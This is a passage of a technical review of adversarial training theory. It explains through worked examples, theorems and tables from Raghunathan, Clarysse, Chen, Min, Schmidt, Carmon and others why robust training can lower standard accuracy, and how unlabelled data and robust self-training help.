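As an illustration, take 10 stairs with m = 1, no noise, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, and suppose that the training points are the anchors 0 to 4. (These values are for the example only and are not the settings of the simulations.)

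Standard training draws the line y = x. The line fits all five points and has no roughness, so no other curve can beat it. It's also right at anchors 5 to 9, which it has never seen. Its only errors are at the perturbed inputs, where it is off by ε, and its mean squared error is

$$\delta\varepsilon^2=0.01\times0.0625\approx0.0006.$$

Robust training penalises this line because the attacker can move the training point 3 to 3.25, where the line gives 3.25 instead of 3. To avoid the penalty, the curve has to equal 3 at 2.75, 3 and 3.25, and then climb to 4 by 3.75, which it does if λ is small. Beyond 4.25 there are no more training points, so only the roughness penalty determines the curve. The smoothest continuation is a straight line with the slope the curve already has, which is zero on the last stair.

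Suppose the curve stays at 4. It is then off by 1 at anchor 5, by 2 at anchor 6, and so on up to 5 at anchor 9. Each of these stairs has a probability of about 0.0095, so the mean squared error is

$$0.0095\times(1+4+9+16+25)\approx0.52.$$

That is more than 800 times the line's error. The robust curve has no error on the first five stairs, even on the perturbed inputs that the line gets wrong, but this lowers its error relative to the line's by less than 0.0006.

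Treating the continuation as perfectly flat is a slight simplification, because the curve can bend between the three points on each stair. The smoothest curve through all 15 points has a slope of about 0.13 as it leaves the last stair. This lowers the error to about 0.40, which is still hundreds of times the line's error.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved how large this gap in error can become. In their version, each step runs from an anchor to a point ε to its right, and training holds the curve level over the whole step, so the continuation is flat. They let the number of stairs s grow, keep the number of training points proportional to s, and give the upper half of the staircase a total probability of order 1/s. The chance that the training set misses the whole upper half then stays above a fixed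 positive value. When the set misses it, the flat curve falls short by up to about s/2, so its squared error there is of order s². Weighted by the probability 1/s, this adds an amount of order s to the mean squared error. The standard estimator's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/s, so the ratio of the adversarially trained estimator's error to the standard estimator's grows at least as fast as s².

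The proof requires perturbed inputs to be extremely rare, with δ around s⁻⁸. If even one appeared in the training set, the standard curve might also bend and extrapolate badly.

One extra point can be enough to do this. Raghunathan and colleagues started from the anchors 0 to 4 in a staircase of 10 stairs with ε = 0.5 and added single correct points. Another anchor made no difference, because the line already passes through it. But a point in the middle of a step could change the direction of extrapolation, and points near the edge of the training range did the most damage. Solving for the smoothest curve shows how large the change is:

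| Added point | Slope beyond the last training point | Prediction at x = 9 (correct value 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None, or another anchor | 1 | 9 |
| Target 4 at x = 4.5 | −0.18 | 3.2 |
| Target 3 at x = 3.5 | 2.57 | 16.9 |

The points at 3.5 and 4.5 both have correct targets. The point at 4.5 bends the curve downwards. The point at 3.5 holds the curve down just before it has to reach 4, so the curve then rises steeply and overshoots every later stair.

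### What the simulations found

Raghunathan and colleagues simulated the original staircase at many sample sizes. They chose λ separately for each estimator and sample size to minimise standard test error, so a badly set penalty does not explain the results.

With few samples, the robust estimator had the higher standard test error. The difference shrank as the sample grew, and eventually the robust estimator had the lower error. The difference in generalisation gap changed in almost the same way, because the two estimators had similar training errors. The robust curve was also rougher than the standard curve at every sample size, as the explanation predicts. The standard curve was nearly straight at first and became rougher as it began to approach the true staircase.

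The crossover happens because the robust estimator needs only enough examples of an anchor to estimate its value, which it also applies to the neighbouring inputs. The standard estimator has to learn the neighbours from their own rare examples. With the illustrative δ of 0.01, a sample of 25,000 would contain each rare anchor about 240 times but each of its two neighbours only about once. At that sample size, the simulated robust curve was close to the true staircase. The standard curve's error was also low, but higher than the robust curve's.

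In the simulations, the robust estimator had the lower test error under attack at every sample size. In the illustration, the flat curve has a higher error than the line even under attack, with a worst-case squared error of 0.52 compared with about 0.06. But the illustration assumes that the sample misses every rare stair and that λ is close to zero. Samples in the simulations often included some rare stairs, and a larger λ could keep the robust curve closer to a line.

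Plain data augmentation did similar harm with small training sets. It adds randomly chosen members of B(x) to the training data, with the same targets, without searching for the worst one. So the harm doesn't depend on having an adversary, because any learner that fits enough correct points on the steps has to bend its curve.

The small-sample problem comes more from a lack of inputs than from a lack of labels, because the line fitted by standard training already gives nearly correct targets for the rare anchors. Robust self-training uses a model fitted by standard training to label extra inputs for adversarial training.

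### When the true function is flat

If m = 0, the correct output is 0 everywhere and the targets are pure noise. The best predictor is now both robust and simple, and adversarial training consistently gave lower standard error than standard training.

A case with two training points shows one reason. Suppose noise makes the target 0.1 at anchor 0 and −0.1 at anchor 1. With small λ, standard training draws a line through them, falling by 0.2 per stair, and predicts −1.7 at anchor 9. Increasing λ doesn't help, because a straight line has no roughness to penalise. In the simulations, too, the standard estimator at small samples was often nearly straight but had the wrong slope. Robust training has to keep the curve level around both points. With ε = 0.25 and small λ, the smoothest such curve is almost flat beyond anchor 1 and predicts about −0.3 at anchor 9. Flattening the last stair limits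 the damage from noise here, although it ruined the extrapolation when m was 1.

With more data, the curve no longer passes through every noisy target, but robust training still discourages slope. Take a line with slope b that misses a target by r at the anchor. Its worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}(f(\tilde x)-y)^2=(|r|+\varepsilon|b|)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|b||r|+\varepsilon^2b^2 .$$

Standard training minimises only r². The other two terms penalise slope, and the penalty grows with the size of the noise. They push the fitted line toward a slope of zero, which is correct if the true slope is zero but too flat if it is 1.

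Whether adversarial training helps or hurts therefore depends mainly on m, δ and the sample size. It hurts only when m is large, which makes the robust function much more complex than the line, and δ is small, which makes the line nearly right. If perturbed inputs were common, the line would have a larger error, and the standard training set would also contain enough of them to bend the fitted curve. Raghunathan and colleagues note that adversarial training can hurt even without noise (σ = 0). The benefit at m = 0 does require noise, because without it both estimators find the zero function almost at once.

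### From splines to deep networks

The staircase shows that robust training can hurt generalisation even when the best predictor is robust, the model class contains it and the optimiser finds the minimum. It need not resemble a photograph to be a counterexample, but it does not show how much of the 7.9-point loss on CIFAR-10 arises in the same way.

Squared error also makes the damage look larger than it could be in classification. Being off by 5 counts 25 times as much as being off by 1, whereas a wrong label counts as one mistake however far the network's output is from the right one. The 800-fold difference therefore does not indicate how large the effect would be in a classifier.

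There is some reason to think that networks behave like splines, at least between training points. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) studied networks with one input and one wide hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They proved that gradient descent fits the data with nearly the smoothest possible change to the network's initial function, once a suitable straight line is subtracted from the targets. The smoothest change is the one with the smallest weighted integral of the squared second derivative, where the weights depend on the distribution of the starting parameters. For some common choices, such as suitable uniform distributions, the weights are constant and the smoothest change is an ordinary cubic spline.

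The theorem covers ordinary least squares, including the staircase with data augmentation, which is least squares with extra points. But the theorem applies only within the range of the training data, and all the large errors in the illustration are outside that range.

Outside that range, the evidence is less direct. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin once it leaves the training data. Its slope there therefore matters a great deal, as it does for a spline, but neither result establishes what that slope is after adversarial training. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the proof relies on an approximation to gradient descent, the neural tangent kernel, and does not automatically extend to smoother activation functions. A network using one such function, GELU, diverged on both sides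 in the case measured there, though it might have been expected to flatten on one side because GELU approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other.

A second doubt is that the staircase has only one input dimension, while images have thousands. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found a related failure in linear classification with many dimensions. In their problem, one feature is exactly r/2 times the label, and the others are random and unrelated to the label. The attacker can change only the informative feature, and by less than r/2, so that feature's sign always gives the right label.

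The trouble starts when there are more features than training points. Some combination of the random features then separates the training set by chance. The learner finds the classifier with the largest margin, which weights the informative feature and this accidental combination in proportion to the margin each provides. With r = 12, 1,000 features, 50 training points and random features of variance 1, the informative feature provides a margin of 6 and the accidental combination about 4.4. Training against an attack of size 4.5 leaves the informative feature with a margin of only 1.5, so the classifier relies much more on the accidental combination, which is useless on new data. Their formula then gives roughly these errors:

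| | Standard error | Error under an attack of size 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | practically 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial training | 2% | 30% |

As in the staircase, the model class contains a perfect robust predictor, and adversarial training moves the learner away from it when data are scarce. Here, though, even the robust error rises. Clarysse and colleagues prove that it increases steadily with the training budget whenever there are enough features relative to training points. As the ratio of features to training points grows, the gap between adversarial and standard training first widens, then narrows once standard training can't find the informative feature either.

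This failure depends on an attack that directly targets the useful information in the input. Clarysse and colleagues saw it on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker covered part of the image with a 2 × 2 mask. With larger training sets, adversarial training helped again. The usual ℓ∞ attack spreads tiny changes over the whole image, and much of its effect on a model may have little to do with the features that define the class. The result therefore supports the idea that the failure in the staircase example can occur in high dimensions, but it is not direct evidence about the ℓ∞ attacks behind most of the published accuracy losses.

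## Why correct extra constraints can mislead a model

The staircase is a single hand-built problem, and much of the evidence from it comes from simulations. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general result for linear regression without noise, which gives the exact change in standard error when a learner also fits extra, correctly labelled points. The extra points can raise that error whenever they leave some of the model's weights undetermined.

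The target is y = xᵀθ\*, where θ\* holds the true weights. The standard error of a weight vector θ is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[(x^\top\theta-x^\top\theta^*)^2\big]=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top].$$

The matrix Σ determines how much each mistake in the weights adds to the standard error. If the features are uncorrelated and average zero, Σ has their variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of 1 in the weight of a feature with variance 4 then adds 4 to the standard error.

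When there are fewer training points than features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest one, the minimum-norm interpolant. Raghunathan and colleagues compare two of these:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{std}}:\ \text{the shortest }\theta\text{ with }A\theta=y\qquad\qquad \hat\theta_{\text{aug}}:\ \text{the shortest }\theta\text{ with }A\theta=y\text{ and }A'\theta=y'$$

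The standard estimator fits only the training inputs (the rows of A) with their targets y. The augmented estimator also fits perturbed copies of those inputs (the rows of A′) with their correct targets y′. It stands in for adversarial training because a model with zero adversarial loss fits every permitted perturbed copy of every training input.

### One training point and one extra point

In an example with three features, the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). This point determines the third weight but not the other two, so the standard estimator sets those to zero. The point (1, 1, 0) also has a target of 1, so it counts as a consistent perturbation. Fitting it as well requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the shortest pair that does so is (½, ½).

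| | First two weights | Standard error, variances 1 and 4 | Standard error, variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Standard estimator | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Augmented estimator | (½, ½) | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The extra point halves the mistake in the first weight but creates a mistake of ½ in the second, which the standard estimator had right by luck. If the second feature has variance 4, the new mistake adds 4 × ¼ = 1 to the squared error, more than the 0.75 removed by improving the first weight.

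For any true weights θ₁ and θ₂ on the first two features, the augmented estimator sets both to their average, so each is off by |θ₁ − θ₂|/2. With variances λ₁ and λ₂, the extra point therefore raises the standard error when

$$\tfrac14(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2>\lambda_1\theta_1^2+\lambda_2\theta_2^2 .$$

Collecting the terms in λ₁ and λ₂ leaves a factor of θ₁ + θ₂ on both sides. If this sum is positive, dividing by it gives

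$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

If the sum is negative, the inequality reverses. If the sum is zero, the extra point has target 0 and changes nothing. For true weights 1 and 0, the extra point does harm when λ₂ > 3λ₁. If both weights are positive and neither is more than three times the other, it does no harm, whatever the variances are.

### The theorem and its safe conditions

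In general, the training data leave part of θ\* undetermined. The extra points reveal one piece of this part, called v, and leave a perpendicular piece w hidden. The standard estimator misses both pieces, while the augmented estimator misses only w. Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues follows by subtracting the two errors:

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=(v+w)^\top\Sigma(v+w)-w^\top\Sigma w=v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v .$$

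The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The term 2wᵀΣv is negative when missing v had partly cancelled the effect of missing w on the predictions, because learning v removes that cancellation.

In the example, v is (½, ½) and w is (½, −½). Their second components cancel, so the standard estimator got the second weight right. With variances 1 and 4, the benefit is 1.25 and the other term is −1.5, so the standard error rises by 0.25. If both variances are 1, the benefit is 0.5 and the other term is zero, so the standard error falls by 0.5.

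Three conditions each guarantee that extra data do not raise the standard error:

1. Σ is the identity matrix. Standard error is then the squared distance to θ\*, and learning v always shortens that distance.
2. The training points and extra points together span the whole space. Nothing stays hidden, so the augmented estimator equals θ\*.
3. There is one extra point, and its projection onto the directions that the training data leave undetermined is an eigenvector of Σ. Multiplying v by Σ then only rescales it, so Σv stays perpendicular to w and the second term vanishes.

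The main text of the 2020 paper states the third condition more loosely. It requires only the extra point itself to be an eigenvector, but the proof in the appendix uses the projection. The looser condition does not rule out an increase in standard error. For example, with the training point (1, 1, 1), variances 1, 1 and 4, and true weights (2, −3, 1), the extra point (1, 0, 0) is an eigenvector of Σ, but fitting it raises the standard error from 17 to 20.

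Nearly equal variances can also prevent harm. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that no single extra point can do harm if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest and the undetermined part of θ\* is an eigenvector. In the three-dimensional example, the point (1, 1, 0) does harm only when the variance ratio exceeds 3, but this threshold falls towards 2 for points closer to the second axis, so the factor of two is tight.

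### The wrong norm

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the fixed norm of the weights that training minimises, which ignores how the inputs are distributed, and the test error, which depends on Σ. Suppose the learner in the example fits the same two points but minimises θᵀΣθ, so that weight on the high-variance feature counts four times as much. The first two weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the extra point lowers the standard error from 1 to 0.2. Robust self-training uses a related correction.

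In the staircase problem, the norm is the roughness of the curve, and the most costly errors are those in its overall shape.

The size of the harm also depends on the true function. For fixed data, standard error can rise a lot only if ‖θ\*‖² exceeds the standard estimator's squared norm by an amount that grows in proportion to the rise. A large rise therefore requires the true function to be substantially more complex than the simple function standard training finds.

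The Euclidean norm isn't special here. Raghunathan and colleagues also construct an example for learners that minimise the sum of absolute weights, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights. One version has true weights (1, 1, 1) and three possible inputs, each with target 2.5:

| Input | Standard estimator predicts | Augmented estimator predicts |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1, 0), in the training set | 2.5 | 2.5 |
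| (0, 1, 1.5), a permitted perturbation of it | 0 | 2.5 |
| (1.5, 0, 1), not in the training set | 2.5 | 0 |

The standard estimator puts all its weight on the first feature, while the augmented estimator puts it all on the second. If the perturbed input makes up 1% of the test data and the unseen input makes up 9%, the augmented estimator's error is nine times that of the standard estimator.

### When robust accuracy falls too

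Theorem 1 concerns standard error, and one might expect adversarial training to lower at least the robust error. In the linear problem of Clarysse and colleagues, where the attacker targets the one informative feature, it raises both. The formula behind this result is short. Let r/2 be the size of the informative feature and γ the margin that the random features provide by chance. A classifier with weight a on the informative feature and b on the accidental combination has a worst-case training margin of

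$$a\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}\Big)+b\gamma .$$

With a² + b² = 1, the margin is largest when a/b = (r/2 − ε_tr)/γ. On new data, an attack of size ε_te leaves a signal of a(r/2 − ε_te), and the random features add noise with standard deviation bσ. The robust error is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{te}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right).$$

Increasing the training budget ε_tr shrinks the first factor and leaves the second unchanged, so the error rises for every test attack smaller than r/2. Setting ε_te to zero gives the standard error. Clarysse and colleagues show that the result also holds for attackers who may spread a small total change over all the features, because the worst such attack puts the whole change on the informative feature.

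They explain the result by splitting robust error into two parts. An attack succeeds only if the classifier is already wrong or the attack changes its answer, so robust error is at most the standard error plus the susceptibility, the fraction of inputs whose predicted class an attack can change. Adversarial training usually lowers susceptibility enough to offset the higher standard error. But when the attack targets the signal, training lowers susceptibility by making the classifier rely less on the signal, which can raise standard error by more than susceptibility falls.

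Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class. The evaluation tried every position of the attacker's black 2 × 2 mask, so it didn't depend on an approximate attack. Each cell gives the percentage after standard training, then after adversarial training:

| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
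| ResNet34 | 44 → 52 | 50 → 40 | 64 → 66 |
| ResNet50 | 45 → 53 | 47 → 45 | 62 → 68 |
| VGG11 | 40 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 55 → 63 |
| VGG16 | 41 → 50 | 48 → 42 | 60 → 65 |

Clarysse and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each kind of training to minimise robust error, so poor settings are unlikely to have caused the gaps. But they trained on the same 500 images every time, so their results do not show how much the gaps depend on which images were used. The two-point rise for ResNet34 is small enough that the choice of images could matter.

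The training procedure checked only a few promising mask positions per image. Checking more made the attack stronger and reduced susceptibility, but standard error rose by more than susceptibility fell, so robust error increased. This is the opposite of what usually happens with ℓ∞ attacks, where training against a weak attack can leave a network defenceless.

Adversarial training also raised robust error when a pretrained ResNet50 was trained on 20 images from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The task was to tell water birds from land birds under two attacks, one that brightened or darkened only the bird and one that blurred it as if it were moving. Adversarial training began to help at 50 images for the blur and at around 200 for the lighting. Stopping training early reduced the harm, but with 20 images and the lighting attack, average robust error was still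 33.5% after adversarial training, compared with 29.1% after standard training.

### What carries over to deep networks

Theorem 1 applies to any model that is linear in fixed features, however complicated the features are. Very wide networks nearly meet this condition. In the neural tangent kernel approximation, the weights barely move during training, and gradient descent on squared error finds the smallest weight change that fits the data. But the networks researchers train on CIFAR-10 learn their own features and use a classification loss, so applying the theorem to them is a conjecture.

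The theorem also covers only consistent perturbations, which in a linear model must be perpendicular to θ\*, since any other change alters the correct output. An ℓ∞ attack can move the input in every direction, including along θ\*, so the theorem does not describe such attacks on a model that is linear in the pixels. For the theorem to apply, a feature map would have to make the true function constant across the whole perturbation set, as the spline features do for the staircase.

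Measurements on networks fit the idea of a wrong built-in preference. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) separated the test error into bias, which remains after averaging over training sets, and variance, which comes from differences between them. Bias grew steadily with the perturbation budget and made up most of the error, even when the training error was zero. The paper attributes this to strong implicit regularisation, meaning that the training procedure favours some solutions without an explicit penalty. However, a conflict in the data would also appear as bias, so these measurements cannot separate the two causes.

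*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that the choice of norm matters, although it concerns robust accuracy. It studies linear classifiers whose training data can be separated even under attack. Gradient descent on the adversarial loss leads to the classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that resist the attack on every training point. But an ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. In the paper's error bound, limiting only the Euclidean norm multiplies the attack term by the square root of the input dimension, about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Limiting the sum of absolute weights avoids this factor.

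The better norm depends on the data as well as the attack. Limiting the sum of absolute weights should generalise better if only a few features matter, but limiting the Euclidean norm should work better if the true weights are spread out and each input has few nonzero features. Tsilivis and colleagues also rewrote each weight as a difference of two squares. The model could still represent the same functions, but gradient descent reached different solutions, which were more robust on new data in simulations where the original model did poorly. In image networks, they found evidence that the choice of training algorithm affects robustness more as the allowed perturbation grows.

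Recent theory of adversarial training still relies heavily on linear models. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed least squares against an attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance δ. The attack adds δ‖θ‖ to the size of every prediction error, where θ is the weight vector, so it penalises long weight vectors. In high dimensions, training behaves like ordinary least squares with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty on ‖θ‖². Adversarial training thus strengthens the kind of preference for short weight vectors that can do harm in Theorem 1. But Sabelli assumes a fresh example at every step, so the model never fits a fixed training set exactly and the result does not test the finite-sample explanation.

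*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes wide networks less robust. That result also does not establish what happens to standard accuracy.

If scarce data and a mismatched norm cause the harm, more data should reduce it. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that errors fall as data are added when overparameterised linear classifiers are trained with the best regularisation strength and training budget. For deep networks on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training narrows as the labelled training set grows.

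## Whether more data removes the cost

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more data, which seems to contradict an earlier experiment. Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of standard image datasets, but they found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few images and lowered it when there were many.

### Comparing the two experiments

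| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image collections | MNIST, CIFAR-10, nine broad ImageNet classes | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 network | narrow residual network | WRN-40-2, deeper and twice as wide |
| Perturbation set | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ |
| Usual CIFAR-10 budgets | 0.314 for ℓ2, 4/255 for ℓ∞ | 1/255 to 4/255 |
| Largest CIFAR-10 training set | 50,000 | 50,000 |
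| Smallest one plotted | not stated | 1,250 |

Tsipras and colleagues agree with Raghunathan and colleagues that adversarial training helps on small samples of MNIST, but the two groups report different results on the full training set. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues measured a drop in standard accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37%, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that standard and adversarial training converged to the same small error. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the drop to training that had not converged, since it disappeared when they changed the starting weights.

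A result from Tsipras and colleagues supports that diagnosis. When they filled half of each batch with unchanged images, the same kind of network reached 99.17% standard accuracy and 89.51% robust accuracy, compared with 97.37% and 89.92% under purely adversarial training. The network could therefore represent a solution with almost no loss of standard accuracy and nearly the same robustness, but purely adversarial training did not produce it.

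A single curve could fit both CIFAR-10 results. Tsipras and colleagues saw only a weak benefit from adversarial training, and only with few images. Raghunathan and colleagues left their smallest subsets out of the plots because accuracy was so low, but they mention that with about 100 images the adversarially trained network could be slightly better. The curve would show a small benefit at around 100 images, then a loss that grows to a peak and shrinks towards 50,000 images.

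The peak may occur at different training set sizes for the two networks. A narrow network can fit a few hundred images and the points around them, but it may run out of capacity as the training set grows. Extra data would then make the loss worse for that network while helping a wider one. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both networks on the same subsets with the same budget.

Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate their curves and conclude that enough data would close the gap. But the curves stop at 50,000 images, where the gap is still open, and most points average only two training runs. Over this range, a gap shrinking towards zero would look much the same as one shrinking towards two percentage points.

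### How more data can widen the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that the gap between adversarial and standard training can grow with the sample, sometimes without end. Their main example is a two-class problem with normally distributed features, and one feature is enough to show the mechanism. That feature has mean μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative class, with standard deviation σ. The classifier multiplies the feature by a weight between −1 and 1, and its score is that product times the label. Training maximises the average score.

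Let u be the sample average of the feature times the label. Standard training sets the weight to 1 if u is positive and to −1 if u is negative. Adversarial training subtracts ε times the size of the weight from every score, so it uses the feature only if u is larger than ε in size. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero. The expected difference between the two scores on unchanged inputs is

$$\text{gap}=\mu\big[\Pr(0<u<\varepsilon)-\Pr(-\varepsilon<u<0)\big],\qquad u\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\ \sigma^2/n).$$

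With μ = 1 and σ = 2, this formula gives the following gaps. The best possible score is 1.

| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

With one example, noise dominates and both classifiers do badly, so adversarial training can't lower accuracy much. With 25 examples, u is nearly always positive, which is all that standard training needs. But u is still below ε = 0.9 about 40% of the time, and in those cases adversarial training discards a useful feature. As the data grows, u settles near 1, so adversarial training eventually keeps the feature if ε is below 1 and discards it if ε is above 1.

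The gap can shrink extremely slowly when ε is close to μ. It takes 400 examples to fall to 0.16 at ε = 0.9, but 40,000 at ε = 0.99. An experiment that stops earlier could not distinguish this slow decline from the case where ε exceeds μ and the gap never closes. Any extrapolation from CIFAR-10 has the same problem.

When ε exceeds μ, the attacker can push the feature's average across zero, reversing its correlation with the label. The permanent gap therefore comes from a conflict in the data, as in the Tsipras theorem. The score in this problem also differs from accuracy because it keeps rising with the weight even when the sign is already right, so two classifiers that give the same answers can have different scores.

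*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) goes further on the same problem and claims that more data can worsen the robust model's own standard performance. This is correct for budgets above μ. At ε = 1.5, the robust classifier's expected score is 0.30 with one or four examples, 0.11 with 25 and 0.01 with 100. Small samples sometimes overstate the feature's average by enough that adversarial training keeps the feature, which helps standard performance. Such overestimates are rarer in larger samples.

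Min and colleagues also describe a middle range, with ε slightly below μ, in which the loss falls, rises and then falls again as n grows. This pattern does not follow from the loss they define. The robust classifier's expected score is μ[Pr(u > ε) − Pr(u < −ε)]. If ε is below μ, the first probability grows with n and the second shrinks, so the score improves. The temporary rise in loss would appear if training reversed the weight of a feature with a small average, but setting that weight to zero gives a lower training loss. The limits that Chen and colleagues state imply the same reversal, which doubles their gap but does not change when the gap grows or shrinks.

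Min and colleagues built another problem that counts mistakes directly. Inputs lie in numbered columns, with positive points at height μ and negative points at −μ, and the classifier chooses a boundary height for each column. In a column without training data, a tiny penalty keeps the boundary at 0, which separates the classes perfectly. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the attacker can move a positive training point from 0.1 down to −0.2, so adversarial training lowers that column's boundary to −0.2 and puts the negative point at −0.1 on the wrong side. Each newly observed column therefore falls from 100% to 50% standard accuracy, and more data always hurts. But the classifier starts out perfect only because the penalty happens to favour the right boundary, and the attacker can again turn one class into the other.

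The effect is milder in linear regression with a single normally distributed input. Chen and colleagues found that the gap grew with every added example from 1 to 20, even at ε = 0.05. It starts far below zero because a standard fit to one example can be wildly wrong, and adversarial training makes the fit more stable. The limit of their robust loss implies that the gap then settles at less than 0.002 when the noise in the targets has variance 1. The gap therefore widens mostly because adversarial training loses its large initial benefit.

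### Why robust accuracy needs more data

Robust accuracy can require a larger sample than standard accuracy even when the two do not conflict. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two normally distributed classes in d dimensions. The learner can multiply each training input by its label, average the results, and use that average as the weights of a linear classifier.

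Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean +1 or −1 for the positive class and the opposite for the negative class, and noise of standard deviation 5. An attacker may change every feature by 0.5. The true means, used as weights, give almost perfect accuracy with or without the attack. Approximate calculations for the averaged weights give these results:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
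|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | about 99% |

After training on one example, the weights are mostly noise. On a new, unchanged input, this noise is unrelated to the noise in the input, so its effects largely cancel across 10,000 features, while the small true signals add up. An attacker, however, can use the sign of each weight to shift every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum about four times its true value. Training on more examples reduces the noise and removes most of the attack's effect.

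The number of training examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d when the noise is scaled so that one example is enough for standard accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning algorithm can do much better. An attacker can compute the best estimate of the class mean from the training data, then subtract it from every positive input or add it to every negative one. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε in magnitude, the attack is permitted. The training data then no longer helps distinguish the two classes, so every algorithm misclassifies about half the inputs.

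This extra need for data means that a training set can be large enough for ordinary classification and still far too small for robustness. It does not by itself lower standard accuracy. In the table, the averaged weights are accurate on unchanged inputs at every sample size.

Real images follow a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Reaching any given accuracy took many more training images when the test images were attacked than when they were not. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

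The number of examples needed depends on the distribution of the data as well as its dimension. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding removes the attack, and one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of images needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, so MNIST is a poor guide to how much data colour photographs require.

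### Training on images without labels

Additional labelled photographs are expensive, but a standard classifier can label new ones fairly well. Robust self-training uses these labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

1. Collect 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 came. A classifier scores the candidates, and the 50,000 best for each of the ten classes stay in, apart from near copies of test images.
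2. Train a network in the standard way on the 50,000 labelled images.
3. Let this network label the extra images. Its answers are called pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with a robust loss. Carmon and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's prediction.

The pseudo-labels do not have to be perfect. Suppose that 84% of them are right in the problem of Schmidt and colleagues. The correct ones contribute 0.84 of the true class mean to the average, and the wrong ones subtract 0.16 of it, which leaves 0.68. The weights are too short but still point in the right direction, and their length does not affect the classifier's answers. A large unlabelled sample averages away most of the noise. Carmon and colleagues prove that this works with only as many labels as standard training needs, so the additional examples that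 robustness requires can all be unlabelled.

That proof concerns robust accuracy. For standard accuracy, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a guarantee in 2020 for linear regression without noise. It uses the same kind of problem in which extra correct points can raise the standard error. Let Σ again determine how much each mistake in the weights costs, and let θ̂_std be any weight vector that fits the labelled data exactly. Robust self-training then chooses

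$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}=\arg\min_\theta\ (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})$$

among the weight vectors that fit the labelled data and give the same prediction for every input and all its permitted perturbations. The quantity it minimises is the average squared difference between the new model's predictions and the pseudo-labels. Robust self-training therefore stays as close as possible to the standard model, and it measures closeness in the way that matters for standard error. Plain adversarial training keeps the weights short instead, which takes no account of the input distribution.

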